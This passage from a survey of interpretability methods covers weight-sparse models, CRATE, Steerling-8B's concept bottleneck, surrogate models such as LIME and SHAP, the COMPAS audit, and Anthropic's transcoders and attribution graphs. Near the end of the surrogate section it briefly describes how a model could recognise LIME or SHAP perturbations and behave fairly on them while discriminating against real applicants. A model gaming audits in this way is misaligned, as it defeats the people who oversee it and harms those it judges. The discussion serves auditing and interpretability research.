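The true share could be higher because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens. A weight that responds to the subject of a sentence would fail even if its role were clear. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when it could refer to tokens up to eight back. The percentages also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though sparse models scored higher with all four rule-writing models the researchers tried.

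These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. They also show that some of the tangle remains. In Gao and colleagues' model, a neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own description, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### White-box transformers

The name "white-box transformer" belongs to a different design, CRATE, which Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They began by writing down what a good internal representation should be like and derived the network's layers from that. The objective to maximise is roughly

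*R(Z) − R_c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀*

Here *Z* is the set of numbers that represent the tokens, *R(Z)* measures how spread out they are overall, and *R_c(Z; U)* measures how spread out they are within a set of simple patterns *U*. The last term counts the nonzero entries in *Z* and penalises them with a weight *λ*. The objective therefore favours a representation that is varied overall, compact within each pattern, and mostly zeros. Each layer takes one approximate step towards such a representation. A form of attention compresses the tokens towards the patterns, then a second operation sets many entries to zero.

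We can say what each operation in CRATE is for more precisely than we can for an ordinary transformer. But the model still learns its patterns from data, and the objective does not require them to be ones a person would recognise. As with the finite element method, an engineer could know the purpose of every step and still be unable to follow the computation.

Most of the work on CRATE concerns images. In the 2023 experiments, a model with about 22 million parameters correctly labelled about 71 per cent of ImageNet test images, compared with 72 per cent for an ordinary transformer of similar size. A successor with a few hundred million parameters reached 85.1 per cent in 2024. The language versions are small. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, trained some with up to 12 layers, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. By automated measures,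 these models' neurons were easier to describe than those of ordinary transformers, but the models predicted text somewhat less well.

### Routing predictions through named concepts

Unlike either of these designs, a concept bottleneck determines in advance what some parts of the network will mean, by making the network express its input as named concepts before it predicts anything. The largest language model of this kind appears to be Steerling-8B, with eight billion parameters. The company Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and released it in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026).

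Such a model needs training text labelled with concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, describes an automated system that compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. The concepts range from subjects such as sport to tones such as sarcasm.

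Most of Steerling is a transformer that fills in hidden tokens a block at a time. The new part sits just before the final scores. It takes the transformer's numbers for a token and splits them into a contribution from the named concepts, a contribution from a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model forms during training, and a residual that contains whatever is left. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of any possible token is the sum of these parts:

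*score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual*

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 4.0, with 2.1 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the residual. If the concept "football" supplies 1.2 of the 2.1, switching it off lowers the score to exactly 2.8. A user can do this while the model is running, without retraining it.

This sum is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts don't cover. How much a reader learns depends on how much of the score comes from named concepts. Training randomly switches off the residual to encourage the model to use its concepts, but the unnamed concepts remain available. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts",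 which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports.

Guide Labs has since investigated what some of the unnamed concepts mean. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands that people can understand, including British spelling and broken Unicode characters. This is useful, but the design was meant to make such investigation after training unnecessary. The transformer underneath is also as opaque as any other. A reader can see that "football" raised the score of "goal" but not how the network detected that the passage was about football. Madsen and colleagues themselves say they do not claim the entire model is understandable.

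The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling's average score on standard tests is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Because those models had more training, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the concepts. A more informative test by Madsen and colleagues compared matched models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the penalty did not grow with scale. These are the company's own results, and Steerling is small beside the most advanced models, but the penalty is far smaller than that of sparse weights.

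### How undeclared information leaks

A concept can also carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

This can happen because a concept's activation is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model learns to set "sports" to 0.9 for passages about men's matches and 0.6 for passages about women's. A reader would take both values to mean that the passage is about sport, but the difference can make "he" more likely in one passage and "she" in the other. With more than 33,000 concepts, small differences like this could carry a lot of hidden information. The direction in which a concept pushes the scores can also leak information. If the athletes in the model's training text were mostly men, "sports" may raise the score of "he" whenever it is active.

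Switching off "sports" lowers the score of "he" by exactly the predicted amount, so checking the arithmetic does not reveal the problem. The explanation is correct about the number inside the model but incomplete about what that number means. An auditor who looks only at the concept named "gender" may find no sign that the model uses gender.

To catch leakage, someone has to compare each concept's name with what the trained model uses the concept for. Madsen and colleagues had people rate a sample of names against the words that typically go with each concept. On a scale from 1 to 5, the automated names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These ratings support the names in the library, but they do not show that "sports" inside the trained model means only sports.

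### Can users correct the model through its concepts?

If the named concepts control the output as their names suggest, people should be able to use them to fix mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this with 400 short medical cases that physicians had labelled as hazardous or harmless. They call Steerling's concepts medical, but the library is general, drawn from web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

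For each case, the researchers changed the values of the 20 concepts whose activation differed most between the hazards Steerling had caught and those it had missed. On the 132 hazards that physicians had written for the study, the best setting, oddly, switched these concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but turned 25 of the 47 correct detections into misses. Switching off random concepts instead corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, which was not significantly different.

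Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Basu and colleagues mention removing randomness from text generation for only two of the other methods they tested. Steerling was also poorly suited to the task. Before any steering, it flagged 35 per cent of hazardous cases and about 30 per cent of harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart, and changing a few concepts was unlikely to supply the medical knowledge it lacked. Steering might work better on tasks the model already does well. A clinic that tried to improve Steerling's triage by adjusting its concepts would have lost more correct warnings than it gained.

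## How well does a simple model fitted to a black box explain it?

Only someone who can retrain a language model can make its weights sparse or route its predictions through named concepts. A bank that buys a credit score, or a journalist who investigates one, can't change the opaque model behind it, but they can fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one, and read that instead. A global surrogate imitates the opaque model on all inputs, while a local one imitates it only on inputs close to a single case.

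### Copying the whole model

To build a global surrogate, an analyst runs the opaque model on a large set of inputs and records its outputs. She then trains a small decision tree or a GAM, which adds up one curve per feature, to predict those outputs rather than the correct answers to the original task. Finally, she compares the two models on inputs held back from training.

The approach goes back at least to TREPAN, an algorithm that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996 for turning a neural network into a decision tree. Few real cases reach the deeper branches of a tree, so TREPAN generates extra training inputs and labels them with the network's predictions.

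When the outputs are numbers, analysts often measure fidelity as

*R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))*

Here *f* is the opaque model, *g* is the surrogate, *E* is the average over cases, and *Var* is the variance of the opaque model's outputs. A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that always gives the opaque model's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

When the outputs are categories, the simplest measure of fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that judge surrogates by comparing outputs. Agreement can be misleading if one category is rare. If a fraud model flags 2 per cent of payments, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 98 per cent of the time. Some researchers therefore calculate fidelity separately for each category.

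Accuracy on the task has the same formula, with the true outcome in place of *f(x)*. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how far the two scores can diverge. A neural network predicted people's medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear model trained on the same data reached 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the real costs was only 0.67, lower than that of the linear model trained directly on the data.

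The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is surprisingly large. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same cases, the drop would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Sampling or a fitting problem may therefore explain part of the gap. But even a surrogate with a high fidelity score may still miss whatever makes the opaque model accurate.

Fidelity also depends on which cases the analyst tests. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out homes in the lowest and highest tenths by income. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 in the middle range but only 0.29 in the lowest tenth. In the highest tenth, fidelity was again about 0.65, although the network was much less accurate there and predicted real prices worse than the surrogate did.

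Using a surrogate to learn about house prices or illness requires still more evidence. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model cannot by itself establish how the world works. Such an explanation can suggest hypotheses, but they need support from outside the model.

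### A missing interaction and a wrong feature

Two small examples show what a fidelity score can and cannot reveal. In the first, the opaque model is

*f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂*

where *x₁* and *x₂* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term is an interaction, because the effect of each feature depends on the other. An analyst fits an additive surrogate, which may use any curve for *x₁* and any curve for *x₂* but cannot combine them.

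Her best surrogate is *g = x₁ + x₂*. For any fixed value of *x₁*, the product *x₁x₂* averages zero over the values of *x₂*, so no curve for *x₁* alone can capture any of it, and the same is true for *x₂*. The three terms in *f* are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so *f* has a variance of 3. The surrogate misses only the product, so its fidelity is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3.

The missing third matters to anyone who acts on the surrogate. In *g*, raising *x₁* by one always raises the output by one. In the opaque model, the same change raises the output by 1 + *x₂*, so the output rises by three when *x₂* is 2 and falls by one when *x₂* is −2. Here the low score is a useful warning. The analyst could reach a fidelity of 1 by adding a term for the pair, as an explainable boosting machine does.

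In the second example, the opaque model is *f = x₁*. Both features still have mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlation is now 0.95. The surrogate is *g = 0.95x₂*. Its fidelity is 0.95², or about 0.90, even though the opaque model does not use *x₂*.

Changing one feature at a time would expose the mistake. If the analyst raises *x₁* by one and leaves *x₂* alone, the opaque model's output rises by one and the surrogate's stays the same. Testing the surrogate on more real cases would not expose the mistake, because the two features would move together in those cases too.

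A surrogate fitted to both features would use *x₁* and copy the model perfectly. The mistake is likely when *x₁* is missing from the analyst's data, or when she keeps the surrogate small and the algorithm happens to drop *x₁*. Outsiders often lack some of a model's inputs. They may also be unable to query the model, and then they cannot run the test that would expose the error.

Even with full access, the test has a weakness. When two features correlate at 0.95, a case with *x₁* at 2 and *x₂* at −2 almost never occurs, and a trained model's response to it may be largely unrelated to its behaviour on real cases.

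### Explaining one prediction at a time

A local surrogate avoids some of the problems in the first example. Near the point where *x₁* is 1 and *x₂* is 2, the opaque model's output rises by about three for each unit of *x₁* and by about two for each unit of *x₂*. A linear surrogate can describe this well, but only near that point.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It explains one prediction in four steps:

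1. Describe the case in terms a person can understand, such as which words a message contains or which patches of an image are visible.
2. Create thousands of altered versions by removing random words or greying out random patches, and run the opaque model on each.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a few features and fit a linear model that predicts the opaque model's outputs from them, with the heaviest penalties for errors on the closest versions.

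The fit minimises

*Σ w(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with w(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)*

where *z* is an altered version, *D* is its distance from the original, and *σ* sets the size of the neighbourhood. If *σ* is 1, a version at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

In one demonstration, a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism was right on 94 per cent of new ones. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not help with messages from elsewhere. A short list of words revealed this, even though it left out most of what the classifier does.

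Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tone is everywhere in the image. A linear surrogate may also fit badly if the opaque model behaves in complicated ways even close to the case being explained. They suggest estimating the fit on the altered versions of the case and showing the estimate to the user.

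Researchers measure local fidelity by sampling points around the case. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) calculates R² on such a sample. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 points within a fixed radius and calculates the typical difference between the two models' outputs. The measured fidelity depends on the radius. In the interaction example, a linear surrogate is almost exact within a very small radius but becomes less accurate as the radius grows and the product matters more.

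Because LIME alters cases at random, running it twice on the same case can give two different explanations. Other local methods are also fragile. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez cites an experiment in which adding a constant to all the input data led several methods to credit the wrong features, even though the change did not affect the model's performance.

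SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features instead of fitting slopes. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the feature values one at a time. A feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

In the interaction example, the average output is 0, and the output is 5 when *x₁* is 1 and *x₂* is 2. If *x₁* comes first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1, and then *x₂* takes it to 5. If *x₂* comes first, the expected output rises to 2, and then *x₁* takes it to 5. So *x₁* adds 1 or 3, for an average of 2, and *x₂* adds 4 or 2, for an average of 3. SHAP splits the interaction's contribution of 2 equally between them. A reader who sees only the shares can't tell there was an interaction.

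The shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. A made-up set of shares could have the same total, so this isn't strong evidence that the shares are faithful.

### Auditing a risk score from outside

LIME and TREPAN both need to query the opaque model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for auditors who can't query it. The auditor needs only a table of past cases that includes the score each person received and what happened to them afterwards.

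From this table, Tan and colleagues train two GAMs on the same features. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what happened. Since each model is a sum of curves, an auditor can subtract one model's age curve from the other's and see at which ages people receive higher scores than the outcomes justify. Comparing two decision trees in this way would be much harder.

They first tried the method on scores whose workings were partly public. One formula estimated the risk that a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. Fitted to 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features zero weight. The second test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved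 in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used only eight. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

COMPAS was harder. The two models had similar curves for the number of prior offences, but the mimic model gave higher risks than the outcome model to African-American defendants and women, and lower risks to white defendants and men. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low-risk, although the youngest defendants appeared to have the highest risk in the outcome model. The results for this age group are uncertain, because only 3 per cent of the sample were aged 18 to 20.

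None of the mimic models copied COMPAS closely. On its scale of 1 to 10, the GAM's typical error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a linear model and 2.0 for a random forest. If the scores were spread evenly over the scale, an error of 2.0 would mean a fidelity of only about 0.5. The GAM's simplicity is probably not the cause, since the random forest did no better. A shortage of data probably isn't either, because adding 3,000 people reduced the error only to 1.98.

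Tan and colleagues suspect that the table lacks features that COMPAS uses, and devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they examined.

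This makes the result on race hard to interpret. COMPAS might use race, or it might use a missing feature that correlates with race, just as *x₂* stood in for *x₁* in the second example. Tan and colleagues included race deliberately, because a model can be biased against a group without taking race as an input. Their audit, like ProPublica's analysis, is better evidence about the scores than about how COMPAS arrived at them. The scores were higher for African-American defendants than the recorded outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues also point out that the outcomes themselves may be biased because of historical discrimination against African Americans.

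### Turning explanations back into predictors

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests explanations by building a predictor from each one and measuring the predictor's R² against the opaque model on unseen cases.

They compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that draw one curve per feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows what the model's average output would be if every case had a given value of the feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) measures how the output changes over small steps in the feature, using only cases whose values are already close, and adds up the changes. This avoids running the model on unlikely combinations of features.

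SHAP and LIME describe single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer had to convert the results into curves. For each feature, they plotted the credit it received against its value, sorted the cases into 20 bins, and joined the bin averages. To predict a new case, they read one value from each curve and added them up. They fitted only the overall level, so any success had to come from the explanation.

The study covered 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with four kinds of opaque model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives averages for the real datasets. The second column shows fidelity after the researchers rescaled each curve, and the third shows it after they shuffled each curve's values. The last column gives accuracy on the true outcomes as AUC (also called AUROC).

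| Explanation | Fidelity (R²) | After rescaling the curves | After shuffling the curves | AUC on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 | 0.870 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 | 0.845 |

Shuffling made every explanation worse than no explanation, so the test results depend on the content of the curves. LIME gained most from rescaling because its slopes tend to be too small. The difference between ALE and PDP was not statistically significant.

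SHAP's lead depends on whether the features are independent. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when they are, the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible additive summary of a model. In the interaction example, the PDP curves are *x₁* and *x₂*, and their sum is the surrogate that scored 2/3. Consistent with the proof, SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five of their synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP did better on 12 of 13, by 0.096 on average.

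A likely reason is that a PDP evaluates the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a tall person who weighs very little. Tree-based models tend to give moderate predictions for such inputs, while neural networks can give extreme ones. In a synthetic design where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, rescaling the curves raised PDP's fidelity by 59 per cent for the neural network and by 4 per cent for the random forest. Selbæk and Hammer offer this explanation but did not test it directly.

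They also estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1 to 2 per cent at the correlations typical of real tables. Their own results suggest a larger loss, because rescaling raised PDP's average fidelity on the real datasets from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15 per cent. The average would have been even lower if they had not removed one dataset on which PDP failed badly for one model. They disclose this and acknowledge that it removed evidence for their own argument about dependence.

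### Scores that prefer damaged explanations

Researchers have proposed many other scores for explanations, and Selbæk and Hammer tested whether five of them could detect a bad explanation. They damaged the curves from each explanation by adding noise or shuffling their values, then counted how often each score rated the intact version higher. Random guessing would favour the intact version half the time.

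| Score | Average share of comparisons won by the intact explanation |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 32.4% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features, and noise tends to inflate the credit of some features at random. Infidelity, which measures whether the model responds to small changes as the explanation implies, worked well when the noise was heavy. But it scored the intact curves better than the shuffled ones only 35 per cent of the time, apparently because shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged.

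A new method that gives sparser explanations therefore does not necessarily give better ones. Sparseness may help readers, but only if the explanation is faithful.

### Do these results count against transparent models?

On the task itself, the opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive spline model, a GAM with smooth curves, reached 0.900 when trained directly on the outcomes, and the predictor built from SHAP reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin's advice to use transparent models for high-stakes decisions. An organisation that replaced its opaque model with the GAM would lose some accuracy. If it instead explained the opaque model with SHAP, it would keep that accuracy, and the explanation would contain almost as much information about the task as the GAM.

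The gap in this argument is that the SHAP-derived predictor is additive, so it can't express the interactions to which Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage. The explanation therefore leaves out the part of the opaque model that justifies keeping it. A GAM's curves account for all of its predictions, while the SHAP curves account for about 80 per cent of the variance in the opaque models' outputs. A person who receives a decision can't tell whether what the curves leave out determined the outcome.

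The GAM in the comparison also had no pairwise terms. An explainable boosting machine might have closed some of the 0.017 gap while remaining readable. A linear model on the raw features scored 0.883, so most of the performance of any of these predictors on the task was achievable without an opaque model. Selbæk and Hammer say their results don't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit a decision, contest it and change its outcome.

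Their test also cannot show that people understand an explanation, because it had no human participants. A computer read the curves and added up the values. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a method that spread its information over forty features would score well but be useless to a practitioner. In the apartment experiments, people struggled to add up eight coefficients, so there is little reason to expect them to combine a dozen SHAP curves in their heads.

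### If the copy is good, why keep the original?

Rudin argues that a perfect surrogate makes the original model unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong about some cases. She adds that keeping both means troubleshooting two models instead of one. She would call surrogates summaries of the original model's predictions rather than explanations.

The first half of the dilemma seems right when the people reading the surrogate also choose the model. With the New York police formula, for example, an analyst who has found that a complicated-looking score is only 3, 1 and 1 points has no reason to use anything more complicated.

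This argument has less force for an auditor who does not control the model. A journalist who builds a perfect copy of COMPAS can't make the courts use it, but she can use it to show what the courts are relying on. An imperfect copy may be good enough for that. To show that a score treats two groups differently, she needs the copy to closely match the score only on the cases she compares.

The second half of the dilemma assumes that a surrogate has to cover every case. An analyst could claim only that a short rule matches the model on, say, 99 per cent of loan applications from people under 25, and say nothing about older applicants. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the analyst defined the neighbourhood, what share of test cases the surrogate fits acceptably, and where local and global surrogates disagree. Users would then know which explanations to disregard, which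 answers Rudin's complaint that they can't tell wrong explanations from right ones. The surrogate could still name the wrong feature within its region, so the analyst would also have to test the model by changing the features one at a time.

Some philosophers reply that false but useful models are normal in science. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that scientists routinely distort things on purpose to understand them. For instance, a physics teacher may leave air resistance out of a model of a falling stone. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues similarly but requires that users remain aware of where and how the explanation departs from the model. A physicist knows that the simple model works for a stone and fails for a feather. A fidelity score is only an average, so it does not show users where a surrogate works and where it fails.

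Páez compares small global surrogates, such as short rule lists, to the toy models that scientists use to teach and explore ideas. He argues that their value depends on who uses them and for what. A rule list that matches a loan model's decisions in 85 per cent of cases might teach new bank staff roughly what the model responds to. It would be a poor basis for telling an applicant why she was rejected, because the list may be wrong about her case.

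### Surrogates that disagree

An opaque model can have several surrogates that are equally good by every measure the analyst uses. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conflict between fidelity and simplicity. Suppose one tree has 3 questions and matches the model on 85 per cent of cases, another has 7 and matches it on 91 per cent, and a third has 20 and matches it on 94 per cent. None is better than another on both counts, so the choice depends on what the user needs. Two trees can also have the same size and fidelity but use different questions.

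Joshi and colleagues search for a set of such trees instead of one. A fast search proposes candidates, and a logic solver checks whether any tree beats them with slightly higher fidelity or simplicity. An analyst can compare the resulting trees. If they all rely on income, the model is more likely to rely on it too. If half use income and half use postcode, matching outputs can't settle which one matters, and the analyst needs to vary income and postcode separately.

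Ordinary methods for growing trees hide this uncertainty because they return a single tree. Páez warns that a small change in the data can alter a question near the top, which changes everything below it. An analyst who regrew the tree on a slightly different sample might give a rejected applicant a different reason, even though the opaque model had not changed.

An organisation can also mislead people by choosing which surrogate to publish. Suppose that in the second worked example *x₁* is an applicant's age and *x₂* is her years of work experience. A lender's model depends only on age, which might be illegal. The lender could publish the surrogate based on experience and truthfully report a fidelity of 0.90. Nobody who checked that surrogate against real applications would find anything wrong. The same thing would happen without any intent to deceive if an employee tried several surrogates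 and kept the one that looked most sensible.

A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for all the surrogates that fit about equally well, or by fitting her own. If she can query the model, she can also test it by changing only the age on an application. A determined lender might still evade this test. Páez cites research showing that LIME and SHAP can be deliberately manipulated. Methods that alter cases at random often produce unrealistic ones, and a model that recognised these could treat them fairly while still discriminating against real applicants. The regulator would therefore do better to make small, realistic changes to real applications and to check the lender's past decisions.

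## Can a transparent network explain the inside of an ordinary one?

A surrogate can match a lender's model on every real application and still rely on the wrong feature. Someone who has a neural network's weights can run a stricter test by recording the numbers the network computes at each layer and requiring a more readable network to reproduce both those numbers and the output. If the readable network does, there is some reason to think it follows the same steps as the original.

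This requirement rules out many false accounts. A surrogate for a house-price model has to match one number per house, while a stand-in for a language model may have to match thousands of numbers per token at every layer. But some false accounts can still meet the requirement. Many different algorithms sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one a program used. Olah (2025) uses this example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to explain why a readable part might give the same results as the part it replaces but work differently, which he calls the problem of mechanistic faithfulness.

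### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Because weight-sparse models take so much compute to run, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain an ordinary (dense) transformer that they had already trained. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with a "bridge" connecting the two before every attention layer and every layer of neurons.

Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's numbers into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The decoder is a linear map, so it can only multiply and add. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. This simplicity matters because a more powerful bridge could do part of the computation itself.

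Besides predicting text, the sparse model and its bridges have three training goals:

1. Each bridge should translate accurately in both directions.
2. If a run starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one, the final predictions should match the dense model's.
3. The same should hold for a run that starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one.

A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four layers of neurons. Each of these eight layers can come from either the transparent or the ordinary network, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. Gao and colleagues trained only on combinations that switch between networks once, as an approximation to training on all of them.

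The bridges let a researcher carry an edit from the sparse model over to the dense one. Suppose a sparse channel is +1 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one. To make a double mark look like a single one, she changes the channel by −2. If the decoder gives this channel weights of 0.3 and −0.1 on two of the dense model's channels, she adds −0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. She can also apply only a fraction of the edit.

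Gao and colleagues tried this on two behaviours. When they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and carried over an edit to the quote-type channel, the probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. The other task was to put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". An edit to a channel that tracks whether a line began with a word such as "while" made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

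The researchers call these results preliminary. The dense model had only four layers, the researchers chose the channels by hand, and each task used a different sparse model. The edits show that certain directions in the dense model's activations carry the quote type or the kind of line and affect the output, but they don't show that the dense model follows the sparse circuit's steps of detecting a quotation mark, classifying it and copying the result. A researcher might have found the same direction without a sparse model, by comparing the dense model's activations on single- and double-quoted strings. Disrupting each step in both models and finding that they fail in the same way would be stronger evidence.

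There seems to be no published replication of the bridge experiments. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and the 2026 work on single weights mainly concern sparse models themselves. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving refusal or deception, to reduce the computing needed.

### Anthropic's replacement models

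Another approach keeps most of the original network and replaces only its neurons. A transcoder is a wide layer of units, called features, that learns to produce the same output as a layer of neurons when given the same input. Training allows only a few features to be active at once, which tends to make each one easier to describe. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal values at one point but not how the model computes later values from them.

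At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the channels at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and of all later ones. Training minimises roughly

*Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖W‖ a)*

*y* is the real output of a layer of neurons and *ŷ* is the transcoder's approximation of it. The second sum is over features, where *a* is how active a feature is and *W* is the list of all that feature's output weights. The constants *λ* and *c* control how heavily training penalises active features.

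The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million. The research model's transcoder had about 88 active features per token and an average error of about 11.5 per cent. Haiku's had 235 active features per token and an average error of 21.7 per cent.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's neurons with these features, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in half of their test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, half is low for a model meant to explain another. Small errors build up because errors at one layer change the input to the next.

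To get closer to the original, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add a fixed correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors and keep attention on the same tokens as in the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but as with the scores in Steerling, the construction guarantees the match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

Researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the tokens in the prompt affect features, how features affect each other, and how both affect the output. The strength of a link is the activity of the first feature multiplied by its weight on the second. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so an algorithm removes the less important ones. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and reduces the share of behaviour that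 the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Researchers then group related features by hand.

Other teams have taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open models, and the website Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### What the graphs leave out

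The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no causes of their own. Suppose a feature receives 0.8 from one feature, 0.5 from another and 0.7 from an error node. The graph then leaves more than a third of the feature's input unexplained. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes.

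These gaps may be largest where an explanation matters most. In one test, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters to disguise it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like it.

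Because the method takes attention as given, it also can't explain why the model attends to a particular token. In one example, Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph linked this answer to a feature that marks the letter of the correct option, but didn't show how Haiku identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some graphs "essentially useless".

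A later method, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses the problem. It explains attention through pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to, and adds this information to the graphs. Gao and colleagues object that the result is usually not a simple circuit, because the computation is spread across many attention heads.

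Arora and colleagues avoid transcoders by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, which can't exist only in a replacement model. But in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoder features scored substantially better than neurons on measures of interpretability and completeness.

### Testing an explanation on the original

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers can test it by changing a group of features in that model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies.

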